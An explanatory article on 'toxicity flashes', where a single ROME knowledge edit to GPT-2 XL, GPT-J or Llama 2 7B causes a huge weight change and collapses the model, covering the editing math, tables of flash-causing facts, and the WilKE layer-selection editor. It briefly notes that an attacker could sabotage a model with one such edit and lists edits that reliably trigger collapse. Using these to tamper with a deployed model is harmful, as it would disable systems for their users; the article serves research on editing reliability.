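# Toxicity flash: how a single factual edit can break a language model, and how to detect it

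## What a toxicity flash is

A toxicity flash is a sudden and very large change in a language model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) caused by editing a single fact. For example, GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights that OpenAI released in 2019, completes "Spain's capital city," with "Madrid". An editing program can rewrite part of the model so that it answers "Valencia" instead. Most edits of this kind change the weights only a little and leave the model usable, but when a popular editing program named ROME makes this one, the weights change enormously. The edited model answers "Valencia", so the edit succeeds when tested on that fact, but a model in this state typically produces nonsense on everything else. *Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) prints a typical output, in which the model repeats one word over and over.

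*WilKE* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) uses "toxicity" for the side effects of editing and "flash" for a spike in them. The name doesn't refer to offensive text, although "toxicity" means insults, slurs and hate in most writing about language models. Whether factual edits also make models write offensive text is a separate question, with its own experiments. The survey *Editing the Mind of Giants* (Hsueh, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses the plainer term "side effects" and includes distorted knowledge and the loss of general abilities among them. Two other papers describe what appears to be the same event under different names: *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, 2024) calls it "disabling edits", and *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) calls it "model collapse".

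### Why people edit facts

A language model's knowledge stops at the end of its training. A model trained under one American president keeps naming him after the next takes office, and retraining it to correct one name costs far too much. A knowledge edit is a cheaper alternative that changes the trained model directly and should alter only one fact. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, suggested two uses: keeping search models current with breaking news and teaching models about a company's own products.

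Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) built ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to find out where a model stores its facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, they reasoned that being able to rewrite a fact in one place is good evidence that the fact was stored there. They stated that they did not intend ROME as a practical method for large-scale training. Gupta and colleagues note that it is nonetheless widely used in research on making models forget information and on how models work internally. *CounterMoral* (2026) applies it to moral judgements in GPT-2 XL, using ROME's default layer for that model.

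### How ROME writes a fact into a model

A model in the GPT family passes each token (a word or piece of a word) through a stack of layers. Every layer has an attention part, which carries information between tokens, and a small network, the MLP, which processes each token separately using two matrices. ROME treats the second matrix, W, as a store of keys and values. The first matrix and the non-linear function after it turn the token "Spain" into a vector, the key. Multiplying W by the key gives another vector, the value, which adds the layer's information about Spain to the rest of the computation.

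To choose a layer, Meng and colleagues ran the model on 1,000 factual statements, scrambled the subject with noise, and then restored one internal state at a time to see which ones brought back the right answer. Most of the recovery came from the MLPs of the middle layers, at the last token of the subject. ROME therefore edits one fixed layer per model, layer 17 in GPT-2 XL and layer 5 in GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights.

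An edit then takes three steps. ROME first computes the key. The vector for "Spain" depends on the text before it, so ROME has the model generate 50 random snippets of two to ten tokens, puts each in front of the subject, and averages the resulting keys. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, call this average the prefixed key, and a key computed without any preceding text the unprefixed key.

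The next step uses numerical optimisation to find the new value, a vector that would make the model answer "Valencia" to the prompt if the layer returned it for "Spain". The search again puts a range of random prefixes before the prompt, and it doesn't change any weights yet. A second term in the objective penalises any change in how the model continues "Spain is a", so that the model still describes Spain as a country after the edit.

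The last step alters W so that the key retrieves the new value. Meng and colleagues derive this update:

Ŵ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Here W is the matrix before the edit, Ŵ is the matrix after it, k is the averaged key for the subject, and v is the optimised value. Wk is the original matrix's output for Spain, so v − Wk is the change in output that the edit must produce. C describes how the components of keys vary together in ordinary text, and C⁻¹ is its inverse. The program estimates C once from a sample of Wikipedia. The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row.

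The top of the fraction is a column times a row, which gives a matrix, and the bottom is a single number. When the new matrix is multiplied by k, that number cancels and leaves Wk + (v − Wk), so the output is exactly v, as the edit intended. For any other key, say q for "France", the output shifts by the same gap v − Wk, scaled by (C⁻¹k)ᵀq / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk). That ratio is small when q has little in common with k, and C⁻¹ is included to keep it small for the keys that ordinary text produces. The change is called "rank-one" because of its shape. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) explains that the added matrix is one column vector times one row vector, so each of its rows is a multiple of the same row.

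If the numerator stays fixed, a denominator a hundred times smaller makes the whole change a hundred times larger. The formula uses the prefixed key in every position, but the code that Meng and colleagues released does not. Yang and colleagues and Gupta's group independently reported this discrepancy in 2024.

### MEMIT, and edits in sequence

ROME writes one fact at a time into one layer. Its successor, MEMIT, writes thousands at once and spreads the change over several layers, numbers 3 to 8 in GPT-J. For each fact, Meng and colleagues compute how the model's internal state at the top of that range would have to change. They then update the layers from lowest to highest, at each step dividing the remaining change equally among the layers not yet updated. Within each layer, MEMIT solves a least-squares problem that balances preserving old associations against storing new ones, with a weight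 that sets the balance, whereas ROME requires an exact match to the new association. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J with real facts from a question-answering set, MEMIT's edits succeeded 96.7% of the time, against 21.0% for ROME run 10,000 times in a row. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) still uses MEMIT to represent its family of methods.

Sequential editing, which Hu's group calls lifelong editing, means running an editor repeatedly on the same model. Most early evaluations used an easier setup in which they made one edit, measured the result, and began the next edit from a fresh copy of the original model. Keeping a model up to date requires sequential editing, where damage from one edit carries over to the next.

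### CounterFact and the usual scores

The standard test bed is CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false facts that Meng and colleagues assembled for ROME. The facts are false on purpose. An unedited model gives "Valencia" a low probability, so when "Valencia" wins after the edit, the edit must have done it. Another record changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English, and it shows how the three usual scores work:

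- Success (also efficacy or reliability) asks whether the edited model now completes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English".
- The paraphrase score (also generalisation) asks for the same answer when the wording differs and unrelated text comes first.
- Locality (also specificity, or the neighbourhood score) asks whether the native language of Montesquieu is still French.

In the original paper, an edit succeeds if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. By that standard, ROME succeeded on 100.0% of 7,500 CounterFact records with GPT-2 XL, and it scored 96.4% on paraphrases. Its locality was 75.4%, compared with 78.1% for the unedited model, so by this measure the edits did little harm. Hu's group set a stricter standard and required the model to produce the new answer.

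These are averages over thousands of separate edits, so a few ruined models barely change them. Locality can also be misleading for a single model. Yang and colleagues describe an edit to GPT-2 XL that reassigned a product named Motion from Apple to Microsoft. Locality was a perfect 1, but perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from about 68 to 6,275. Another edit, which moved Vanderbilt University to Toronto, scored 0 on locality but left perplexity unchanged. They attribute these results to the small number of unrelated questions the test samples and to how easy the task is, since it only requires completing a few tokens.

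### The definition: edit, edit back, subtract

Hu's group wanted a measure that looks at the weights themselves. Their reasoning starts from an analogy with a database. Someone who changes a record from Madrid to Valencia and then back to Madrid expects to find the database as it was. So they take a model with weights θ, edit the fact, and use the same method to edit it back (a rollback edit), which gives weights θ*. Toxicity is the difference:

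toxicity = θ* − θ

If the rollback restores the model perfectly, every entry of this difference is zero.

The round trip comes from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*. They used it to examine a model's answers, whereas Hu's group examine its weights. They picked questions with several correct answers, edited the model to replace one answer and then restore it, and compared the answers' probabilities before and after. For example, Scranton and America are both correct answers to where Joe Biden was born, and after the round trip the model was much less able to give either. With ROME on GPT-2 XL, the target answer almost always came back, but in the easier half of their tests about 67% of the other correct answers ended up less probable than at the start.

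ROME's equation shows why something should remain even when nothing goes wrong. Write v₂ for the value that the optimiser finds on the way back to "Madrid". If both edits use the same key, the two changes add up to

(v₂ − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The value for "Valencia" no longer appears. The residue depends on the distance between v₂ and Wk, the vector that the layer returned for Spain before any edits. Many different vectors can make a model output "Madrid", and the optimiser's objective doesn't require it to find the original one, so we would expect an ordinary edit to leave a small residue.

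The definition depends on restoring the fact by a second edit. A user who has kept a copy of the original weights, or of the update, can simply remove the edit. *OneEdit* (2024) describes a system that caches the parameters of each edit and removes them when a later edit contradicts the fact. Toxicity as Hu's group defines it therefore measures how cleanly an edit can be reversed with the same editing method, and a large value does not mean that the model cannot be restored.

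### Flash and buildup

To see how the residue behaves over time, Hu and colleagues made 1,024 edits in sequence on GPT-2 XL and on GPT-J, using a random sample of the CounterFact facts that the model already answered correctly. They tracked the L2 norm of the edited matrix, which measures its overall size as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The norm rises in steps as edits accumulate and ends up hundreds of times larger than at the start.

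Toxicity buildup is slow growth in the norm, to which every ordinary edit adds a little. Hu's group suspect that edits disturb weights that serve several purposes, so that a change made for one fact affects others, but they did not test this. A toxicity flash is a sudden jump in the norm caused by editing a single fact. Editing Spain's capital causes one in both models. When the researchers removed such facts from the sample and ran the sequence again, the jumps disappeared and the norm grew far less overall, though it still rose and the model still got worse.

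A flash also does not depend on earlier edits, although the problem was discovered during a long sequence of them. In tests that they describe as informal, Hu's group changed the order of the edits, and the same facts still caused the spikes. Each of those facts produced the same spike when it was the only edit made to a fresh model.

### What the plots measure

The line plots in *WilKE* do not measure toxicity quite as the paper defines it. The paper defines toxicity as a difference between two sets of weights, so its size is the norm of that difference. The plots show the norms of the original and current matrices as separate lines, and *WilKE* treats the gap between the lines, which is a difference of norms, as the magnitude of toxicity.

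A matrix with two entries shows the discrepancy. Suppose the original weights are 3 and 4, with norm 5, and editing changes them to 4 and 3. The norm is still 5, so the gap between the lines is zero, but both weights have changed. Their differences are 1 and −1, which have a norm of about 1.41. If editing instead changes the weights to 300 and 400, the norm rises to 500, and the gap and the norm of the difference are both 495.

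The gap can understate the change but never overstate it. This matters little for a flash, because if the norm of a matrix grows a hundredfold, the difference must be at least 99 times as large as the original matrix. It matters more for buildup, because a change at right angles to the original weights that is 10% as large as the matrix increases its norm by only about 0.5%. The slow growth in the plots is therefore a lower bound on the real drift. The shaded maps beside them, where darker spots mark larger changes in the weights, are closer to the definition.

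Some of the plots also involve no rollback. To compare layers, Hu and colleagues took individual facts, such as Spain's capital, made one edit at each layer in turn, and plotted the norm before and after. The gap between the two norms includes the requested change, such as Madrid to Valencia, along with any excess. By the paper's definition, this gap is not yet toxicity, because nobody has tried to restore the fact. But the spike already appears after the edit, so in practice "toxicity flash" refers as much to the size of the edit itself as to what remains after a rollback.

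## How single edits were found to break a model

ROME came out in 2022, but for almost two years nobody reported that a single edit could ruin a model. Gupta and colleagues at Berkeley did so in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, released in January 2024. Two groups in Beijing, Yang and colleagues and Hu and colleagues, reported it in February, and each described the failure as previously unreported. Gupta and colleagues later wrote that they had seen it first and that the other two groups had found it independently.

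### A breakdown partway through a long run

Gupta's group wanted to know how many edits a model could withstand. They drew four random samples of 1,000 facts from CounterFact, with no subject repeated within a sample, and used ROME to make each sample's edits one after another on GPT-2 XL and on GPT-J. During editing, they checked whether new edits succeeded and how many earlier edits the model still reproduced. They also tested the model on four ordinary language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive and whether two sentences mean the same thing. Each task had 200 examples, split evenly between the two possible answers.

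For a while nearly every edit succeeded, although the model slowly lost some of the earlier ones and got worse at the language tasks. Then, within a few edits, it lost almost all the facts that ROME had written into it, and new edits began to fail. Its F1 scores on the language tasks dropped to zero, which means it got no positive examples right. This happened after about 100 edits in one sample and about 1,000 in another. The distance between the edited matrix and the original jumped at the same point.

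A breakdown after hundreds of edits could come from accumulated damage or from the latest edit alone. To find out which, the researchers took the facts that had coincided with breakdowns and applied each one as the first edit to a fresh model. The fresh model broke too. On average, its edited matrix was 3.339 × 10⁻⁴ from the original, compared with 8.156 × 10⁻⁷ after an ordinary edit. These are L2 distances divided by the number of neurons in the layer, so their ratio is more informative than either figure. The ratio is about 409, somewhat less than the "three orders of magnitude" given in the paper's text.

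Gupta's group warned that an attacker could sabotage a model with one of these disabling edits. Hu's group also traced the jumps in their long editing run to particular facts, though they tracked the overall size of the matrix rather than its distance from the original.

In the same experiments, another editor, MEMIT, also broke down suddenly, after about 1,400 edits to GPT-J and about 4,000 to GPT-2 XL. But a fresh model survived when the researchers began with the edit that had come just before MEMIT's breakdown. They suggested that MEMIT is sturdier because it spreads each change over several layers. Ordinary training with a limit on how far each weight could move made the models steadily worse, without any sudden failure. Gupta's group concluded that disabling edits were "a fundamental limitation of ROME", but dropped that view two months later when they traced the problem to the released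 code.

### Testing CounterFact one fact at a time

Yang's group used ROME to edit GPT-J with each CounterFact fact separately, starting from the original model every time. They then measured each edited model's perplexity on 50 English sentences from books, news, Wikipedia and the web. A few edits made the perplexity extremely high. The group tested the 30 edited models with the highest perplexity on three standard benchmarks, and their average scores were close to random guessing.

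The search then expanded to four editors, three models and a second dataset, ZsRE, which words facts as questions. The third model was Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta with seven billion weights. The whole search took about 43 days of computing on one A100 processor. A model counted as collapsed if its perplexity exceeded 1,000. By that standard, single ROME edits from CounterFact broke GPT-2 XL in 77 cases, GPT-J in 85 and Llama 2 7B in 21.

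The table shows the worst case for each model. In PIQA, the model chooses between two answers to a question about everyday physics. In HellaSwag, it picks the most sensible of four endings to a passage, and in LAMBADA, it supplies a missing last word.

| Model | State | Perplexity | PIQA | HellaSwag | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | original | 68 | 0.708 | 0.400 | 0.446 |
| GPT-2 XL | after one edit | 179,838 | 0.527 | 0.257 | 0.000 |
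| GPT-J | original | 50 | 0.754 | 0.495 | 0.614 |
| GPT-J | after one edit | 184,391 | 0.519 | 0.262 | 0.000 |
| Llama 2 7B | original | 37 | 0.785 | 0.571 | 0.681 |
| Llama 2 7B | after one edit | 7,751 | 0.509 | 0.261 | 0.001 |
| Guessing | | | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.000 |

A perplexity of 184,391 is worse than random guessing. GPT-J chooses among roughly 50,000 tokens, so a model that gave each the same probability would have a perplexity of roughly 50,000. To have a higher perplexity, a model has to concentrate probability on the wrong tokens.

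Yang and colleagues also compared the weights of two edited copies of Llama 2 7B, the one that collapsed most severely and a stable one. The edited layer's weights had changed far more in the collapsed copy. The other two groups found the same sign, although Yang's group chose its cases by perplexity rather than by the size of the change.

Like ROME, Knowledge Neurons can break a model with a single edit. This method looks for the individual neurons that hold a fact and alters them. In a smaller test on the first 1,000 CounterFact facts, Yang's group found that single edits with Knowledge Neurons often caused a collapse.

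### What a broken model writes

*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* includes three samples from GPT-J after it broke down. Given the start of a sentence about the network that aired *The Tonight Show with Jay Leno*, the model wrote "CBS" dozens of times, with an occasional full stop. A prompt about the language people use in Kentucky produced "Finnish" over and over, followed by a few nearly coherent sentences about Finland. A prompt about the tourist attractions of Toronto's twin city produced a string of commas and small words, with "Syrian" and "aid" scattered among them. None of the three contains offensive text.

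These samples come from models that had also been through a run of ordinary edits, which may have added to the damage. In an example from Yang's group, a single ROME edit taught GPT-J that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter, and the model then produced meaningless text. Unlike the facts in CounterFact, this one is true, so the failure doesn't depend on the new fact being false. It is also the kind of news that knowledge editing is supposed to add.

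Collapsed models typically repeat themselves, but Yang's group point out that they can also write text with little repetition, as the Toronto sample suggests.

### Which facts do it

Hu's group published a list of the facts that caused flashes. To find them, they followed each ROME edit with a rollback edit. Facts that cause a flash tend to be easy to edit in but hard to roll back, so the researchers kept the facts whose rollback succeeded less than 10% of the time. They then checked the remaining cases by hand for an abnormal rise in the weight norm. This left 11 facts for GPT-2 XL and nine for GPT-J, with seven on both lists.

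| Prompt | Original answer | New answer | Flash in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslim follows the religion of | Islam | Christianity | both |
| Germany is a part of the continent of | Europe | Antarctica | both |
| iOS is created by | Apple | Microsoft | both |
| Spain's capital city, | Madrid | Valencia | both |
| Nintendo is based in | Kyoto | Toronto | both |
| iPhone, produced by | Apple | Boeing | both |
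| Paris is a part of the continent of | Europe | Antarctica | both |
| Xbox is a product of | Microsoft | Dodge | GPT-2 XL |
| Thor is affiliated with the | Avengers | FIFA | GPT-2 XL |
| The official language of Kalajoki is | Finnish | Chinese | GPT-2 XL |
| Thorleif Haug is a citizen of | Norway | Italy | GPT-2 XL |
| Syria, which has the capital | Damascus | Georgetown | GPT-J |
| Xbox is from | Microsoft | Chicago | GPT-J |

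Yang's group gathered their own collapse cases into a set named HardCF. The counts for the three models add up to 183, but the set has only 107 different facts, largely because GPT-2 XL and GPT-J broke on many of the same ones. The published examples for GPT-2 XL include moving Nintendo to Toronto and crediting the iPhone to Boeing, both of which are also on Hu's list for that model. The two groups didn't know of each other's work, and one tracked weights while the other tracked perplexity, so this overlap is good evidence that a toxicity flash and a single-edit collapse are the same event.

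Yang and colleagues noticed that in most of the facts that broke GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subject is a single common word, such as "France", "Minecraft" or "Canada", at the very start of the prompt. Hu's list fits this description except for Kalajoki, a Finnish town whose name comes late in its prompt, and Thorleif Haug, a Norwegian skier with a two-word name. In the facts that broke Llama 2 7B, the subjects are instead usually names that end in a full stop, such as "Clint Murchison, Jr." and "Bandai Co., Ltd."

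To build a larger test set, Yang's group used GPT-3.5 to write new false facts with the same features. They gave it 30 of the hard cases as examples and suggested subjects from a list of about 400 well-known single words. It produced 1,392 different facts. The researchers used ROME to edit GPT-2 XL with each one and kept the 469 that raised perplexity above 1,000 as a dataset called HardEdit. It includes the false claims that Gates founded Tesla and that France is famous for the Pyramids.

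About 34% of the facts generated with a common word at the start of the prompt broke GPT-2 XL, roughly a hundred times the rate for CounterFact (about 0.35%) under the same editor and threshold. Yang and colleagues discarded the other two thirds, which did not push the model over the threshold. A common word at the start of the prompt is therefore a strong warning sign, but it does not fully explain why an edit breaks the model. They left the cause open in this paper and returned to it in June 2024.

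More recently, *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler et al., 2026) introduced a graphical tool for trying out edits and used it to make three ROME edits to GPT-2 XL that earlier studies had not examined. Placing China in Antarctica, with "China" as the first word of the prompt, multiplied the model's perplexity by 50 and produced a weight change about three orders of magnitude outside the normal range. The other two edits did no harm. One had a two-word subject, "Sri Lanka", at the start of the prompt, and the other had a one-word subject, "Germany", in the middle. Benz and colleagues chose the three edits to test the published pattern, and all three results matched it, though three edits are too few to establish a rate.

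### Hard facts in sequence

Yang's group also edited each model with the 107 hard facts in HardCF, one after another, and then repeated the experiment with 107 facts chosen at random from the rest of CounterFact. After the random facts, Llama 2 7B edited with ROME had a perplexity of 37.5, almost the same as before editing, and its benchmark scores had barely changed. After the hard facts, its perplexity was about 119 billion.

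MEMIT shows a similar contrast on Llama 2 7B, where perplexity rose to about 100 after the ordinary facts and to about 68,500 after the hard ones. Gupta's group had found that a model could withstand a troublesome fact when it was MEMIT's first edit, but the damage from a series of such facts evidently accumulates. MEMIT kept GPT-2 XL intact, with a final perplexity of about 73, but only 23 of its 107 edits to that model succeeded, and an editor that mostly fails to make the requested changes has less opportunity to do damage.

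Two other methods, constrained fine-tuning and MEND (which trains a separate network to produce the weight changes), ruined Llama 2 7B with both the hard and the ordinary facts. They therefore have a broader problem with sequential editing than ROME and MEMIT, for which the type of fact matters.

### How often it happens

Yang's count makes it possible to estimate the risk. For GPT-2 XL, 77 harmful facts out of 21,919 is 0.35%, or about one in 285. If someone picks n facts at random from the dataset, the chance of including at least one harmful fact is approximately

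1 − (1 − 77/21,919)ⁿ

This gives a chance of about 30% over 100 edits and about 97% over 1,024, the length of Hu's runs. The chance reaches 50% at just under 200 edits. GPT-J's risk is slightly higher. Llama 2 7B's is lower, at about 9% over 100 edits and 63% over 1,024.

These figures agree reasonably well with what Gupta's group saw. A random sample of 1,000 facts should contain three or four that break GPT-2 XL. The first should come after a few hundred edits on average, but that number will vary a lot between samples. In the group's experiments, breakdowns came after about 100 to 1,000 edits, and the distance between the edited and original weights rose in steps in every sample.

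The same arithmetic helps explain why average scores hid the problem for so long. At this rate, about 26 of the 7,500 edits that Meng and colleagues tested would have been harmful. Even if all 26 had scored zero on locality, the average would have fallen by at most about a third of a percentage point. Less severe damage may still be going unnoticed. *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that single edits consistently make models more uncertain, across several models and editors, and concludes that current tests substantially overestimate how reliable such edits are.

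The calculation assumes that facts are drawn at random from all of CounterFact, which few real uses of editing would do. Hu's group, for example, used only facts that the model already answered correctly, which may be more or less dangerous than the rest. The wording of the facts also matters. Yang's group saw no anomalies when they used ROME to edit GPT-J with facts from ZsRE, whose test set has 10,000 records. But someone whose prompts mostly open with the name of a country or a well-known product could face a much higher risk than one in 285.

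## The view that the edit goes into the wrong layer

Hu and colleagues blame toxicity flashes on ROME's use of one preset layer for every fact. Meng and colleagues chose the presets (layer 17 in GPT-2 XL, layer 5 in GPT-J) by averaging their tracing results over many facts. Other researchers mostly kept these settings. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) takes both layer choices from Meng's papers and also uses layer 5 for Llama 2 7B. But an average can hide large differences between facts. Hu and colleagues argue that a model draws different facts from different layers, and that a flash happens when ROME writes a fact into a layer that plays little part in recalling it.

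### Pattern unmatch

Hu's group give the example of the prompt "Thor is affiliated with the", which GPT-2 XL completes with "Avengers". At one layer, "Thor" might produce a strong key that retrieves most of the model's information about the Avengers. They call this a pattern match. Three layers later, "Thor" might produce hardly any response, and the value there might contribute nothing about the Avengers. They call this a pattern unmatch. The layers are hypothetical, and the terms are relative because they compare one layer with another for the same fact.

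Editing an unmatched layer requires a very large weight change, because a small key needs much larger weights to produce the same output. If the key and output were single numbers, raising the output by 5 would take a weight increase of 5 with a key of 1, but 500 with a key of 0.01. The same is true of ROME's full equation. If the key is 100 times smaller and the required change in output stays the same, the numerator shrinks by a factor of 100 and the denominator by 10,000, so the weight change is 100 times larger. Hu's group describe the result as severe overfitting to one fact.

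### Evidence from activations, layers and tracing

An edit this large could come from a very small key or from a very large required change in the layer's output, which Hu and colleagues write as δ. They measured both at every layer of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, for facts that cause flashes and for ordinary facts. At the preset layers, the keys of the flash facts were smaller by several orders of magnitude, while δ was not unusual enough to explain the jump. This is good evidence that a tiny denominator inflates the weights, but weaker evidence about why the denominator is tiny, which Yang's and Gupta's groups attribute to an inconsistency in ROME's released code.

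When Hu's group edited the facts about Muslims, Spain, the iPhone and Paris at one layer after another, the preset layer produced a spike in both models, but some other layers did not. Several of the layers that MEMIT edits could also produce a flash. Moving the edit can therefore prevent a flash, but this doesn't show that the model stores the fact in the layer where the edit goes smoothly, because a layer can produce a strong key for "Spain" without holding anything about Madrid.

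To find where the facts come from, the group used causal tracing, the scramble-and-restore procedure that Meng used to choose layers. They traced eight of the 11 flash facts in GPT-2 XL and eight ordinary facts. For the flash facts, the MLPs that mattered most were always in the first five layers, far below layer 17. For the ordinary facts, the important layers varied widely.

The tracing fits the theory but leaves some gaps:

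- The eight traced flash facts all have a one-word subject at the start of the prompt. Hu's group left out Kalajoki and Thorleif Haug, the two exceptions to that pattern, and also Thor, their own example. The early layers may therefore have more to do with short opening subjects than with flashes.
- The group traced no facts in GPT-J. ROME's preset there is layer 5, already close to the range where the flash facts turned up in GPT-2 XL, yet GPT-J flashes on most of the same facts.
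- If the important layers for ordinary facts are scattered, many of those facts don't come from layer 17 either. ROME still edits them there without a flash, so editing away from the traced layer cannot be enough to cause one.

Causal tracing is also imprecise. Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues (2026), in *LOKI*, point out that Meng's version restores ten consecutive layers at once and attributes the effect to the middle one. That makes it hard to tell neighbouring layers apart.

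### How WilKE chooses a layer

Hu's group built an editor, WilKE (Wise-Layer Knowledge Editor), that picks a layer for each fact. In the notation used for ROME above, with a subscript for the layer, the chosen layer is

l* = argmin ‖ δₗ / (‖Wₗ‖ kₗ) ‖

"Argmin" means the layer that makes the expression smallest. The division by kₗ is shorthand, since one vector can't be divided by another. δₗ is the change in output that the edit needs at that layer, so a layer that needs a smaller change scores better. kₗ is the key, and a stronger key also improves the score. ‖Wₗ‖ is the size of the matrix, which puts layers with large and small weights on a common scale.

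The researchers first considered choosing the layer with the strongest key. They added δ because the required change also differs from layer to layer. When they removed either the key or δ from the rule, WilKE's performance fell sharply in both models. Removing the size of the matrix made only a slight difference.

The smallest change to a matrix that adds δ to its output for a key k has norm ‖δ‖/‖k‖. Dividing by the size of the matrix gives that change as a proportion of the existing weights. WilKE therefore selects the layer where the edit can be smallest relative to the existing weights. Such a rule would avoid flashes whatever caused them, so its success does not show that the model stores the fact in the chosen layer.

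The rule is also slow to apply. ROME searches numerically for a new value at one layer, but comparing δ across layers requires a search at each candidate layer, and GPT-2 XL has 48 layers. Hu's group acknowledge the added time but consider it worthwhile at this stage of the research.

### Results after 1,024 edits

Hu and colleagues tested WilKE on a sequence of 1,024 CounterFact edits, each followed by a rollback edit. After each edit, they measured the three usual scores, which they call effectiveness (success), generality (paraphrases) and locality. They also measured how many original answers the model still gave after the whole sequence of edits and rollbacks, both for the edited facts and for a separate set of unedited facts. The overall score is the harmonic mean of all five percentages, an average that low values pull down sharply.

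| Model | Editor | Overall score | Effectiveness | Generality | Locality | Edited facts restored | Other facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 9.3 | 15.8 | 8.8 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 7.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 13.2 | 92.5 | 55.1 | 35.0 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | WilKE | 19.3 | 70.7 | 51.0 | 12.7 | 16.1 | 13.1 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 8.7 | 28.7 | 20.7 | 4.6 | 10.9 | 5.8 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 0.0 | 32.1 | 23.8 | 9.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
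| GPT-J | WilKE | 14.6 | 71.3 | 50.6 | 7.4 | 19.1 | 8.5 |

The paper reports average relative improvements over the best rival of 46.2% on GPT-2 XL and 67.8% on GPT-J. On a 100-point scale, the score rose 6.1 points on GPT-2 XL, from MEMIT's 13.2 to 19.3, and 5.9 points on GPT-J, from ROME's 8.7. The GPT-2 XL result is also uncertain because its 95% confidence interval (13.7 to 24.9) overlaps MEMIT's (5.7 to 20.7). The intervals for GPT-J do not overlap.

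MEMIT beats WilKE on effectiveness, generality and locality in GPT-2 XL, but it does worse overall because so few of the original answers remain after its edits and rollbacks. That loss matters less to someone who wants the new facts to stay. The test doesn't measure how many new facts remain after later edits, because it rolls each edit back.

Over the run, WilKE's locality, the share of unrelated prompts that still got the right answer, was only 12.7% on GPT-2 XL and 7.4% on GPT-J, which is too low for either model to be usable.

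The comparison with ROME is more favourable to WilKE. Both editors change one layer per fact, and WilKE's effectiveness is several times higher. Avoiding flashes probably accounts for some of this. But WilKE also spreads its edits over many matrices, while ROME puts all 1,024 into one, so ordinary buildup in any single matrix should be slower too. This table has no ROME run without the flash facts, so the two benefits are hard to separate.

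All the editors, including WilKE, got worse as edits accumulated. *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) attributes the failure of long editing runs to overlap in how models store facts, which makes a change to one fact interfere with others. The overlap appeared in every language model examined, so choosing a better layer is unlikely to remove it.

Hu's group list other limits. They tested only factual knowledge, and only in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which are old and small by current standards. They also concede that a fact may be spread over several layers, in which case no single layer would be the right one.

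### Why MEMIT rarely flashes

MEMIT also edits preset layers (13 to 17 in GPT-2 XL), but its flashes are much less visible. Hu and colleagues think that spreading the change over several layers partly hides them, because each matrix receives only part of it. They don't consider this a cure, because they think MEMIT still misses the layers that hold many facts, and that changing more layers makes edits interfere with one another more. They blame this interference for MEMIT's steeper decline later in the run.

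The equations suggest another reason. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, write out the update that MEMIT and similar editors make to a matrix. For a single fact, it simplifies to

r(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (1 + (C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Here r is the change in output that the layer has to produce, and C now includes the weight that MEMIT gives to preserving old associations. ROME's update has the same form without the 1. As the key shrinks towards zero, so does ROME's denominator, and the update becomes very large. MEMIT's denominator never falls below 1, so a tiny key produces a tiny update, and the edit fails without ruining the model. This may be why MEMIT left GPT-2 XL intact in Yang's test with hard facts but failed to make most of the edits. If so, MEMIT would resist flashes even if it edited a single layer.

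### Later tests of layer choice

Evidence against WilKE's premise had appeared a year before the WilKE paper. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and found many outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, as Hu's group would expect. They then made ROME edits at nine different layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding each fact's tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer they tried except the last. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information from other layers.

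These results undermine causal tracing as a guide to where to edit, but they provide little evidence about flashes. The experiments counted an edit as successful if it raised the probability of the new answer, and an edit that ruins the model can raise that probability a lot. At the rate Yang's group found for GPT-J, a sample of 652 facts would include only two or three whose edits break the model.

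A preset layer can also be wrong for a whole model. *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?* (2024) describes a search of every layer of Llama 3 8B, in which layer 1 did best on many measures. Layer 1 also did best in Llama 2, for which earlier researchers had recommended layer 5. A better preset would fix that problem without a separate choice of layer for each fact.

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, measured how much editing could gain from choosing a separate layer for each fact. They tried every layer for every fact in five datasets, then compared the best result for each fact with the result from the best single layer for the whole dataset. The gap is an upper limit on the benefit, because no selection rule could do better than the best result for each fact. On CounterFact, 98.7% of edits in GPT-2 XL succeeded with the single layer, against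 100% with the best layer for each fact. The gap was 0.05 points for Llama 2 7B, and there was none for Gemma 3 12B. It was wider on WikiBio, a dataset built from biographies, at 82.6% against 89.0% in GPT-2 XL. Using a layer chosen by causal tracing gave only 68.9% there. The best layers differed between models but were largely the same across datasets.

Datta and colleagues ran this comparison with R-ROME, a corrected version of ROME, and scored only whether the edit succeeded, so the comparison doesn't test whether choosing a layer for each fact prevents flashes in the original ROME. The results suggest that one well-chosen layer works for almost any CounterFact edit, which would be unlikely if many facts needed their own layer.

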